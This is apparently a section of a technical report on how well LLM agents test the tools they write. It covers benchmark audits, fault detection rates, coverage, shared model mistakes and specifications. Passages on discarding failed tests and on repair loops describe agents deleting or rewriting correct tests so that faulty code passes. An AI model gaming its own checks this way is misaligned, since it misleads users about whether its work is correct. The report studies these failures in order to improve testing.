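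Human-written tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in a popular coding benchmark, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. In 49 of them (35.5%), the tests required details that the task description didn't. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so valid solutions failed before the tests checked their behavior. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audited problems were selected for difficulty, but these 49 alone make up about 10% of it.

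This problem affects the fourth level of scoring less, because the agent reads whatever interface the new server offers. gpt-5.1's tools did relatively well at that level, scoring 60.4% after repair. This may mean that the unit tests undervalue tools that work but have a different interface.

That figure compares how far the agent fell short of a perfect grade with the original tools and with the new ones, so it isn't the share of tasks solved either. If the agent's grade was 0.8 with the original tools and 0.6 with the new ones, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.4, and the score is 50%. Oddly, the printed formula gives a score of zero whenever the agent does a task perfectly with the original tools, however good the new ones are. Either the formula contains a misprint or the scores are hard to interpret. In both cases, the rise from 37.2% to 60.4% is more informative than the numbers themselves.

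Some of the expected values may also be wrong. Most came from recordings of real calls to the original servers, but where there were too few recordings, a language model wrote extra tests from the schema. Human reviewers checked the collection, but any wrong values they missed would count against correct tools.

The evidence that running code mainly fixes crashes still holds despite these problems, because it doesn't rest on this benchmark alone and the increase in the number of servers that run is too large to be an artefact of scoring. It is less certain that the remaining failures are mostly wrong answers, since some are probably correct answers in an unexpected form.

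### Results with the schema supplied, and with newer models

One way to isolate implementation errors is to give the model a correct schema. In *MCPGen*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the schemas for 911 tools in 100 projects and asked them to write only the code, in a single attempt. Even with the schemas supplied, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote tools that passed their tests only 63.8% of the time.

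For GPT-5.1 the figure was 58.3%, about twice its score on ordinary tests when it also had to design the interface. The two benchmarks use different tools and scoring, so we can't tell how much of that gap comes from interface errors. Surprisingly, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, got 53.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.2. The tests may partly measure whether the code follows a project's conventions, which has little to do with programming skill.

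Yang and colleagues then put all of a model's tools into their project at once. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 45% of projects to work, although 62.3% of its tools passed individually. They conclude that tools which are correct in isolation often fail together. The gap alone doesn't show this, since a single faulty tool can break a project. If faults were independent, the tools in a nine-tool project (roughly the average size) would all work only 1.4% of the time. The 45% rate is so much higher that the faults must be concentrated in certain projects, or the project tests must miss a lot of them.

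Their failure records are better evidence of interface problems. In another task, the tools already existed, and the models had to complete a half-finished workflow and write a program to run it. Of 743 failed runs with a usable record, 31.9% contained a call whose inputs did not match the tool's schema, so the system rejected the call before any of the tool's code ran. Errors in logic and control flow accounted for only 13.5%. But a program sorted the failures by their error messages, so the count may have missed workflows that ran to the end and produced a wrong result.

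Crashes are less common with newer models, though not with all of them. On the two benchmarks in *Is Bash All You Need?*, calls to saved tools succeeded 94.0% and 96.4% of the time for Opus 4.8, but only 83.7% and 80.1% for GPT-5.5. A call presumably counts as a success if it returns without an error, so the faulty median function would score 100% on any set of non-empty lists of numbers.

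## How many faults generated tests catch

A test can miss a fault because it never tries an input on which the code goes wrong, or because it tries such an input but has the wrong expected value. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, similarly divides a test into the code that sets up the inputs and calls the function, and the check on the result. Compiling and running a test shows that it works as a program, but getting the expected values right is still an open problem.

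The faulty median function takes the element at position `n // 2`, so for a list of even length it returns the upper of the two middle values. The table shows four tests that an agent might write for it. The names in the last column come from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026).

| Input | Expected value | On the faulty function | On a correct function | Kind of test |
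|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | returns 2, passes | returns 2, passes | weak |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 3 | returns 3, passes | returns 2.5, fails | fault-enforcing |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | returns 3, fails | returns 2.5, passes | fault-revealing |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2 | returns 3, fails | returns 2.5, fails | invalid |

The test that enforces the fault is worse than having no test for lists of even length. The agent has already seen a test with such a list pass, so it has no reason to check again. If someone later corrects the function, the test will fail and the correction will look like a mistake.

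An input *triggers* a fault if the faulty program and a correct program give different outputs for it. A test *detects* the fault only if its expected value is also right, so that the test fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. All three tests of [1, 2, 3, 4] trigger the fault, but only the one that expects 2.5 detects it.

### Tests written with and without the code in view

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured shared mistakes most directly, in *On the risk of coding before testing*. To collect faults that models really make, they had five models write ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python problems. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The problems came from HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974 short tasks) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that use 139 software libraries). Each task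 has a description, a correct reference solution and a set of tests.

Konstantinou and colleagues ran every solution on those tests and kept the ones that ran without crashing but gave at least one wrong output. They then dropped any solution that failed more than half of the tests. If a task still had several faulty solutions, they kept only the one that failed the fewest tests, so the remaining faults were hard to catch.

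Next, they had the models write tests under two conditions. In the first, the conversation contained the task, then the faulty program presented as the model's own answer, then a request for tests. This is roughly the position of an agent that has just written a tool. In the second, the model got only the task description, in a new conversation. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The gap ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and was statistically significant for all five models.

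The two conditions differed in whether the conversation contained the code, though the paper describes them as testing first and coding first. An agent that has already written a tool should therefore be able to get the same benefit by asking for the tests in a new conversation without the code.

A further experiment separated the effects of the description and the code. Adding the code to the description lowered fault detection by 13.2 points on average. Giving the model the code instead of the description lowered it by 15.1 points, which was not significantly different for any model. The description therefore hardly helps once the code is in the prompt, although only the description correctly states what the program should do.

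Konstantinou and colleagues also tried more elaborate prompts, which had the models summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and correct their own tests. With all three, the fault detection rate was still 13 to 16 percentage points lower than with the description alone. On MBPP, even deliberately vague descriptions led to better fault detection than the full description with the code.

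Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explains the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 ended up with 7,789 tests when it questioned its own tests and 4,374 when it worked from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Tests written from the description ran 97.4% of the lines on average, and tests written after the code ran 96.8%. Tests from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more. This suggests that the difference lies in the expected values. A model that sees the faulty median function is more likely to write 3 where it should write 2.5. This is an inference, because Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected values directly.

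The share of all faults that such tests catch is probably much higher than 25% or 14%, because the selection removed every crash and every fault that most tests would expose. But an agent that runs its code and fixes the crashes has also removed the easy faults, and those that remain may closely resemble this sample. Another limitation is that all five models are small or old by current standards. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but it is unclear whether their tests catch a larger share of the mistakes they still make.

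Even in the better condition, the tests missed three-quarters of the faults. A fresh conversation removes the faulty code from the model's context, but the same model still reads the same description and may misunderstand it in the same way.

### Reaching a fault without noticing it

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured triggering and detection separately on a larger set of even harder faults. The same five models wrote 233,300 programs, some from deliberately flawed task descriptions, and 73,785 of the programs were faulty. Many of the faults were easy to find, and about 16% changed the output of more than 99% of the tests. Hamidi and colleagues kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of the tests triggered, then selected the hardest one for each task and model, which left 6,066 faults.

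A model then wrote about 60,600 tests, from which the team assembled small test suites. They picked tests at random and kept each one that raised the suite's score on one of three common measures of thoroughness:

- Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run.
- Branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes that the tests reach, such as both the true and the false side of an `if`.
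- The mutation score comes from making many small changes to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and counting how many of these changes make a test give a different result.

| Measure used to build the suite | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | about 1–2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | about 1–2% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | about 1–2% |

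So the tests often triggered the fault but almost never detected it. In the most extreme case, small suites triggered 81% of GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench but detected only 0.7%. Using all the tests instead of small suites raised detection only to between 3% and 8%, depending on the benchmark.

These rates are far below the 14% that Konstantinou and colleagues found with the same models. Harder faults and smaller suites explain part of the difference, and the handling of failed tests may explain another part. Konstantinou and colleagues changed their test generator to repair only tests that didn't compile, while Hamidi and colleagues used the same generator with its default settings. If those settings also let the model revise tests that compile but fail, those revisions would remove many of the tests that had found a fault.

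Hamidi and colleagues also kept the triggering inputs and had a model write new expected values from the task description, without seeing the code. For suites built with the mutation score, average detection rose from about 2% to about 8%, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. Detection did not change for the other suites. They attribute this to the inputs staying the same, which is unconvincing because the inputs also stayed the same in the suites that improved.

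### The limits of coverage

Coverage is popular because a program can measure it without knowing any right answers. For the same reason, it can't show whether the tests' expected values are right. The test that expects 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] counts as much towards coverage as the one that expects 2.5.

Tests can also reach full coverage without including the inputs that would expose a fault. The faulty median function contains no `if`, so a single test on [3, 1, 2] runs all of it and scores 100% on both statement and branch coverage. Coverage measures only existing code, so it doesn't show that the function lacks the code to average the two middle values of an even-length list.

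The mutation score has a similar weakness. A test that expects 3 for the list [5, 1, 4, 2, 3] would fail if someone changed `n // 2` to `n // 3` or `n - 2`. That failure shows that these changes break the function on that list, but not that the original function was correct for other lists.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines when coverage and mutation scores are useful. In the study, 11 models wrote 101,123 tests for the buggy and corrected versions of 318 methods from 17 Java projects. All the bugs were real. When the models worked from correct code, both measures helped compare *models*. Those with higher average coverage also tended to write tests that caught more bugs. Working from correct code matches the situation of a developer who trusts the current code and wants to catch bugs that later changes introduce.

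When the models worked from code that might already be faulty, coverage no longer reliably indicated how well the tests detected faults. Mutation scores couldn't be used at all, because mutation testing requires every test to pass on the original code, which excludes the tests that expose its bugs. An agent testing a tool it has just written is also working from code that might be faulty.

They also found that, among test suites written by the same model, coverage was only weakly related to the number of bugs found, even when the code was correct (the correlations were typically below 0.2). The number of tests was no better a guide. An agent usually has one model write all its tests, so neither measure helps it much in judging which of its test suites are good.

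### Mistakes that models have in common

If models tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, a test written by one model may share the faults of code written by another. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this homogenization. In the paper's comparison of programs written by models and by people, the models' errors clustered tightly, while the people's errors were spread over many different kinds. Test suites built mainly from model output also missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than they appeared to miss bugs in model-written ones.

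This could be good news for self-written tools, because a model wrote their faults too. An agent needs tests that catch the mistakes models typically make, even if they miss mistakes that only people make.

There are two reasons to doubt this. The first is that the miss rate for model bugs may look low partly because bugs that no test exposes aren't counted. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed all the tests in LiveCodeBench, a popular coding benchmark, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. Those tests exposed errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones.

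Benchmarks like LiveCodeBench get their expected values from a correct reference solution, so the model only influences the inputs. A habit shared by the coder and tester can then help catch faults, if it leads the tester to try inputs on which models often fail. But when the model also writes the expected values, a shared misunderstanding makes the faulty code pass.

Ma and colleagues also tried this second arrangement. Three models wrote 50 complete tests, including the expected outputs, for each of a set of competition problems. Few of the tests agreed with the reference solution, and the suites often caught less than 60% of the wrong programs that people had submitted. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily. On problems with official tests available, the solutions did substantially better on the self-made tests than on the official ones. The models are old now, but this is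 what one would expect if code and tests share mistakes.

The evidence therefore suggests that homogenization is mainly a problem for self-written tools. An agent that forgot about lists of even length when it wrote a median function is also likely to forget them when it chooses what to test.

### Discarding the tests that find the fault

Suppose an agent writes three tests for its median function. The tests for [3, 1, 2] and [5] pass, and the test that expects 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] fails. The agent can change the function, change the test or delete the test. If it deletes the test, the function is still faulty but passes both remaining tests.

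Many test generators are designed to keep only tests that pass on the current code. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) describes one of them, Meta's TestGen-LLM, which discards every test that doesn't pass the first time it runs. The tool has no independent source of correct answers, so it can't distinguish a test that has found a bug from one with a wrong expected value. The remaining tests protect the code's current behaviour against later changes, which was the tool's purpose. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey, warned that a passing test might be as wrong as the code it tests, and would then enforce the incorrect behaviour.

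Deleting failed tests makes some sense, because most of them are wrong. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that about half of the generated tests failed, and suggests that incorrect expected values may have been the main reason. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) had three older models write tests for the reference solutions of HumanEval. Running the tests produced 151 errors, and 64% of them were failed checks on a result. The code was supposed to be correct, so nearly all of these failures were presumably false alarms.

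Charoosaei and colleagues measured what is lost when a generator filters out failing tests. They made small changes to code from 145 past updates to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and kept only changes that the project's own tests missed but that some model-written test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code and the faulty new code and wrote a test for each fault. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed on the faulty code. A normal generator would discard any test that still failed after that, but the researchers kept and classified these tests.

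| Kind of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas | What a normal generator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% | discards it |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% | discards it |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% | keeps it |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% | keeps it |

A generator with this filter keeps none of the tests that reveal the fault, because they all fail on the current code. Between 11% and 29% of the tests it keeps enforce the fault, depending on the project. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should.

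Between 11% and 14% of the failed tests had found the fault, so anyone who kept them all would have to examine seven to nine failures to find each real one. That is a lot of work for a developer with thousands of tests, but an agent that has written five tests for one small function could easily examine every failure. *TestMap* (2026), which presents a system for managing generated tests, recommends keeping failed tests as evidence. The system also keeps a record of repaired tests, because a test that passed only after several failures and repairs provides different evidence from one that passed immediately.

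These numbers come from artificial faults and a single small model, whose prompt contained the code but no separate description of what the code should do. An agent that still has the user's request might do better. But the filter would have the same effect in any system that requires tests to pass on the current code. LATM avoids this problem because it takes its expected values from a dataset and abandons a tool that keeps failing.

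### Whether writing tests improves an agent's repairs

Tests that rarely detect faults might still help an agent fix code, for example by showing it what the code does. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Each agent had a simple set-up and could decide whether to write tests.

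Some models wrote tests far more often than others. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models also differ in other ways, so these results don't show that tests are useless. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions for four of the models and ran them on the same tasks again.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in output tokens |
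|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 | 304 | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 300 | 291 | −14.0% |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 started writing tests on 93% of the tasks, but its total stayed the same because it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. The two models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer tasks, and the data don't rule out a real loss. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

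The content of the test files may explain why they mattered so little. All five models that wrote enough tests to analyse used more statements that print a value than statements that check one. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and five checks per task. A printed value can help an agent understand the code, but the agent still has to decide whether the value is right. It may then repeat a misunderstanding it had when it wrote the code.

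This result may not carry over fully to self-written tools. The projects in SWE-bench already have tests written by people, and the agents could run those under either instruction. A new tool, such as a median function, has no existing tests, so the agent's own tests may matter more.

### What three passes can establish

The calculation for LATM's three test questions works for any number of tests. If a tool is wrong on a share *p* of its inputs, and the agent draws *n* test inputs independently and at random and has the right expected value for each, the tool passes every test with probability

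(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tool that is wrong on 20% of inputs passes three such tests 51% of the time.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the error rate after a series of passes. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which the passes would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
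| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent needs 59 passes to bring the bound down to 5%. Running 59 tests of a small function takes almost no time, but the agent also needs 59 correct expected values.

Self-made tests break all the assumptions behind these numbers. An agent doesn't draw its inputs at random, and it tends to pick short, tidy examples. The tests are also not independent, because an agent that doesn't think of even lists for one test probably won't think of them for the next. Ma and colleagues use a standard approximation for this, in which *n* tests with an average correlation *ρ* are worth only

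*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three tests are worth 1.5, and the tool that is wrong on 20% of inputs passes them 72% of the time instead of 51%. No number of such tests is ever worth more than 1/*ρ*, which is two in this case. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, detection levelled off in just this way. A hundred random inputs per problem, all with correct expected values, caught about 83% of the wrong programs.

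Shared mistakes in the expected values put a firmer limit on what testing can achieve. Suppose there is a chance *s* that the model has misunderstood the task and that all its expected values repeat the misunderstanding. The faulty tool then passes with probability

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the model has misunderstood the task in half of the cases where its tool is faulty (*s* = 0.5), and each test has a 20% chance of catching the fault in the other half (*p* = 0.2), a faulty tool passes three tests 76% of the time. It still passes 59 tests 50% of the time, and more tests would not lower that figure, because tests only help when the model has understood the task.

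### How likely a tool is to be faulty after it passes

A user would rather know how likely a tool is to be faulty once it has passed its tests. That also depends on what share of tools were faulty before testing. This example assumes that 40% were, and that the tests never fail a correct tool. The 40% is not a measured rate, but it isn't far from some published figures. For instance, 32% of the programs that Hamidi and colleagues generated were faulty.

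Of 1,000 tools, 400 are then faulty and 600 are correct. With a detection rate of 25%, the tests catch 100 of the faulty tools and let 300 through, together with all 600 correct ones. So 300 of the 900 tools that pass are faulty, or 33%. With a detection rate of 14%, the tests catch 56 and let 344 through, and 344 of 944 is 36%. In general, Bayes' rule gives

P(faulty | pass) = *f*(1 − *d*) / [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]

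where *f* is the share of tools that are faulty, *d* is the detection rate and *a* is the false alarm rate, which is zero so far.

A pass therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 40% to 36% if the tests were written with the code in view, and to 33% if they were written without it. Writing the tests without the code in view almost doubles the detection rate, but the chance of a fault after a pass falls by only three percentage points because both kinds of test miss most faults. To get the share of faulty tools among those that pass below 5%, the tests would have to detect about 92% of faults.

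The result changes with the assumptions:

| Faulty before testing | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Faulty among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 0% | 33% |
| 40% | 14% | 0% | 36% |
| 40% | 52.5% | 0% | 24% |
| 10% | 14% | 0% | 9% |
| 40% | 14% | 14% | 40% |
| 40% | 14% | 30% | 45% |

The 25% detection rate applies only to hard faults, so the third row assumes that half of the faulty tools have easy faults and that the tests catch 80% of those, which gives an average detection rate of 52.5%. This is probably more accurate for tools that an agent has never run. The fourth row may be more accurate for a strong model that writes simple tools. Few of the tools that pass in that row are faulty, mainly because few were faulty to begin with.

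The last two rows drop the assumption that tests never fail a correct tool, which is doubtful given the evidence on wrong expected values. If the tests fail correct tools as often as faulty ones, passing is not evidence that a tool is correct, and the chance of a fault stays at 40%. If they fail correct tools *more* often, a pass makes a fault more likely. This can happen with fault-enforcing tests. An agent that takes its expected values from the code will pass its own mistakes, and a correct function may fail a test based on a misunderstanding of the task. An agent that trusts such a test might rewrite the correct function until it passes.

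## Where a test's expected answers can come from

More tests can't correct a misunderstanding, so an agent needs expected values that depend less on its own reading of the task. The table lists five main sources of such values and shows how each could expose the faulty median function, which returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4].

| Source | How it exposes the fault | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification | A rule for lists of even length gives 2.5 | Someone has to know and write the rule |
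| A general property | Reversing every number's sign should reverse the median's sign | Someone has to think of a property that is true |
| Agreement | Several programs and tests disagree about this list | Many runs of the model |
| Labelled cases or live data | A past case with an even number of orders has a known answer | Past cases, or access to a running service |
| A separate model | A second model works out 2.5 for itself | Another model session |

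### A written specification

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much a specification adds to a test. One of their tasks is a function called `parse_range`, which turns a short text into a list of whole numbers. The ticket (the short description that a programmer would get) covers only two cases: "2-5" becomes [2, 3, 4, 5] and "7" becomes [7]. One model's draft worked like this, with the names changed:

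```python
def parse_range(text):
    if "-" in text:
        ends = text.split("-")
        first, last = int(ends[0]), int(ends[1])
        return list(range(first, last + 1))
    return [int(text)]
```

The draft handles both cases in the ticket, but it returns an empty list for "5-1" and ignores the last number in "1-2-3", returning [1, 2]. A tester with only the ticket might try "5-1", but would have to guess whether the right answer is an empty list, [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] or an error. Two of the specification's five rules cover the cases in the ticket. The other three require an error when the first number is larger than the second, when the text is malformed, and when the text is empty.

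Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a more careful draft, which rejects "5-1" with a clear message but stops on "1-2-3" with an obscure error from Python's number conversion. Haeri and Ghelichi count the second case as an omission, although their rules require only an error.

In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three drafts of eight such functions, working from the tickets alone. Of the 48 drafts, 30 were faulty. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code, and a model repaired the drafts that failed. Haeri and Ghelichi judged the final code with hidden tests they had written by hand. All conditions used the same drafts, and only the tester's prompt changed between them, except in one condition that had twice as many tests.

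| What the tester received | Faults caught, out of 30 | Code correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket | 0 | 38% |
| The ticket, with twice as many tests to write | 3 | 42% |
| The ticket, and an instruction to plan which behaviours to test | 2 | not measured |
| The ticket, and an instruction to test invalid and boundary inputs | 18 | 60% |
| The ticket and the specification as a paragraph | 27 | not measured |
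| The ticket and the specification as a checklist, with one test per rule | 30 | 100% |

Without any tests, 38% of the drafts were correct, and tests written from the bare ticket did not improve on that. Planning hardly helped either. Most of the improvement came from the content of the specification. Turning the specification into a checklist helped the tester catch the last three faults, all in a function that splits a sum of money. When the tester had the relevant rule in a paragraph, it did not write a test that triggered the fault.

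Haeri and Ghelichi then added Opus 4.8 as a third coder. They also allowed a second round of repair for the tester that had been told only to try invalid and boundary inputs. For each of the three coders, 62% of the final code was correct without the specification and 100% was correct with it.

A specification also protects the tester from the influence of faulty code. Konstantinou and colleagues found that detection fell from 25% to 14% when a model could see the faulty code. Haeri and Ghelichi made the same comparison with 24 faulty drafts. Without the specification's rules, the tester caught seven of them when the code was hidden and none when it was visible. With the rules, it caught all 24 in both cases.

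The specification also reduced false alarms from 33% to 0%, but this result comes from only three functions. One of them converts column numbers into Excel's column letters. In all three attempts at testing it, the tester without the specification expected column 0 to cause an error, but the reference solution returns an empty string. The 33% therefore seems to come from the tester repeating the same mistake on this function.

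A later experiment gives better evidence. Models rewrote eight functions from Python's standard library, working from incomplete tickets, and the real library supplied the right answers. The tester's suites rejected correct code in 68% of checks without the rules and in none with them.

#### How far the result goes

The 30 faults came from five of the eight functions, with six faulty drafts each. The median function was one of the other three, and all six of its drafts were correct. Across all 18 functions of this kind, the specification led to more correct code on nine and made no difference on the other nine. That is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.002), but the sample is much smaller than the number of drafts suggests.

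Haeri and Ghelichi also wrote most of the tickets, rules and hidden tests themselves, so tests based on the rules had a good chance of matching the hidden ones. To address this, they used six functions whose behaviour comes from published standards and common conventions, such as the format of internet addresses. For these functions, the tester caught all the faults when it had the specification and 32% when it didn't.

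The gap between the results with and without the specification depends a lot on the set-up, however. When Haeri and Ghelichi ran the same drafts through a different service, Sonnet 4.6 caught all 30 faults without any rules, instead of 18.

Another limitation is that the coding model never received the rules. Someone with a specification would normally give it to both the coder and the tester, which might prevent many of these faults. The results on HumanEval+, whose problems are well specified, fit this explanation. Five models wrote 360 solutions to 24 of those problems, and only 22 of the solutions were faulty. Testers caught 13 of the faulty solutions with a checklist and 14 without one, so the specification brought no gain. Haeri and Ghelichi also used eight small algorithmic tasks of their own and found no faults to catch.

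Even with a complete specification, the tester has to choose the test inputs. In one case, a function split a list into chunks of a given size, and its specification required an error for any size below 1. The tester tried 0, which causes an error in Python even if the function doesn't check the size, and so missed that −1 caused no error.

The model calls for all this cost about $7 per thousand functions, hardly more than testing without a specification. The main effort is working out what should happen on unusual inputs. The checklists had about five rules per function. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, the number of faults detected fell from 30 to six.

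### Requirements written before the code

Developers often write down what a program should do before anyone codes it. Tests based on these requirements can't copy mistakes from the code, but the requirements may leave out details a tester needs.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, collected 5,086 requirements and the developers' own tests from eight open-source projects. Each requirement describes one situation in short steps that give the starting point, what happens, and the expected result. An agent received the requirement, the names and inputs of the relevant functions, and a copy of the project without the code it had to test. The team ran each test on the real code, and then on many versions of that code, each with one small deliberate change.

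In a sample of 2,051 requirements, the agent with the highest pass rate (Codex CLI with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) wrote a test that passed on the real code 82.8% of the time. Only 33.8% of its tests also caught every change that the developers' test caught. This standard is strict, and the agent's passing tests still caught 91% of those changes on average. But most of the incomplete tests ran a changed line and passed anyway, so they didn't check the result closely enough.

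More expensive models didn't close the gap. GPT-6 Sol cost 30 times as much per test as the smaller GPT-6 Luna, but its share of complete tests was only three percentage points higher.

Qi and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete tests and traced at least 90% of each agent's shortfalls to something the requirement didn't state. In one project, the requirements named a few fields of a server's response, while the developers' tests compared the whole response. When one of the researchers added the missing detail to 17 such requirements, the number of complete tests rose from two to 14. The researcher had learned what to add by reading the developers' tests, so the increase is closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect. It does show that the agents could write the tests once they knew what to check.

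### General properties

Some checks need no expected value for a particular input. A property is a statement that holds for every valid input, and in property-based testing a program generates many random inputs and checks the property on each. For example, if you reverse the sign of every number in a list, the sign of the median should reverse too:

```python
assert median([-v for v in values]) == -median(values)
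```

The faulty function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. For [−1, −2, −3, −4] it returns −2, but the property requires −3, so the check fails. It fails on exactly the lists for which the function is wrong, without anyone having to work out the correct medians.

But a function that computes the mean would pass this check on every list. To catch it, an agent could also check that at least half of the numbers are no larger than the result and at least half are no smaller. The mean of [1, 2, 30] is 11, which fails because only one of the three numbers is that large. The faulty median function passes this second check, so the agent would need both.

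A model can also invent properties that aren't true. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model write properties from the tickets and run them on random inputs. These caught 28 of the 30 faults, compared with 18 for ordinary tests of invalid and boundary inputs. But two of the 15 sets of properties rejected the correct reference solution because they required an error for the Roman numeral IIII. The specification forbids only invalid characters, so the reference solution reads IIII as 4. Many people would agree that IIII should cause an error, but whether it should depends on what the function is for, which random testing can't determine.

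### Agreement among programs and tests

Another approach is to generate many programs and many tests and see which agree. CodeT, a system from 2022, chose among candidate programs this way. The idea is that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so programs that behave alike and pass many tests are probably right.

Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, use agreement to check the tests as well. Their system, ConVerTest, first writes the inputs for each test and leaves the expected value blank. The model then completes each test several times, and the system keeps the most common version. Separately, the model writes several programs, questions each one about possible mistakes and revises it. The system runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group gets a score:

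number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group)

A program from the best group becomes the reference, and the system discards every test that this program fails.

Suppose a model writes five median functions, two correct and three with the `n // 2` fault. It also writes four tests, with the inputs [3, 1, 2], [5], [1, 2, 3, 4] and [2, 4]. The right answers for the last two are 2.5 and 3.

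| Expected values for [1, 2, 3, 4] and [2, 4] | Score of the correct group | Score of the faulty group | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 3 (both right) | 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 | 2 × √3 ≈ 3.5 | correct |
| 3 and 3 (the first is wrong) | 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 | 3 × √3 ≈ 5.2 | faulty |

In the first row, the tests outweigh the faulty majority. In the second, a single wrong expected value makes the faulty group win, so the system discards the test of [2, 4], the only one that exposed the fault.

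Voting on a single expected value has the same weakness. It removes occasional slips, but when most attempts share a misunderstanding, it makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen. Suppose there are two possible answers and the attempts are independent. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 15% of the time.

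Taherkhani and colleagues report that, on two sets of Python problems, ConVerTest raised the share of valid tests by up to 39% over the methods they compared it with. With Gemma, a fairly small Google model, only 35% to 51% of the tests on one set were valid without ConVerTest.

The model's tests still miss faults that the model never thinks of. On the functions with published standards, Haeri and Ghelichi combined up to eight independent test suites, all written without the specification. One suite caught nine of 29 faults, two together caught 15, and eight together also caught 15. The suites repeated the same obvious inputs and never included, for instance, an internet address with a leading zero in one of its numbers.

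In a longer process, GPT-5.3-codex listed the requirements, wrote tests and then repaired both code and tests for up to three rounds. It got 72% of the functions right, the same as with a simple instruction to test invalid and boundary inputs. When given the specification, the same model got 100%. A model that repairs both code and tests can change a correct test to match faulty code, which then passes.

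### Labelled cases

Sometimes people already know the right answers for past cases. Amazon's warehouse system, described by Kujanpää and colleagues, is a deployed product that uses such cases. In the main results, it took 42% less time per alarm with Qwen3 32B and made up to 53% fewer errors with a different model, GLM-4.5-Air. Because the tools return such short answers, the main agent can also call them directly instead of through a sub-agent. In a separate comparison, that change alone cut the median time by another 62%.

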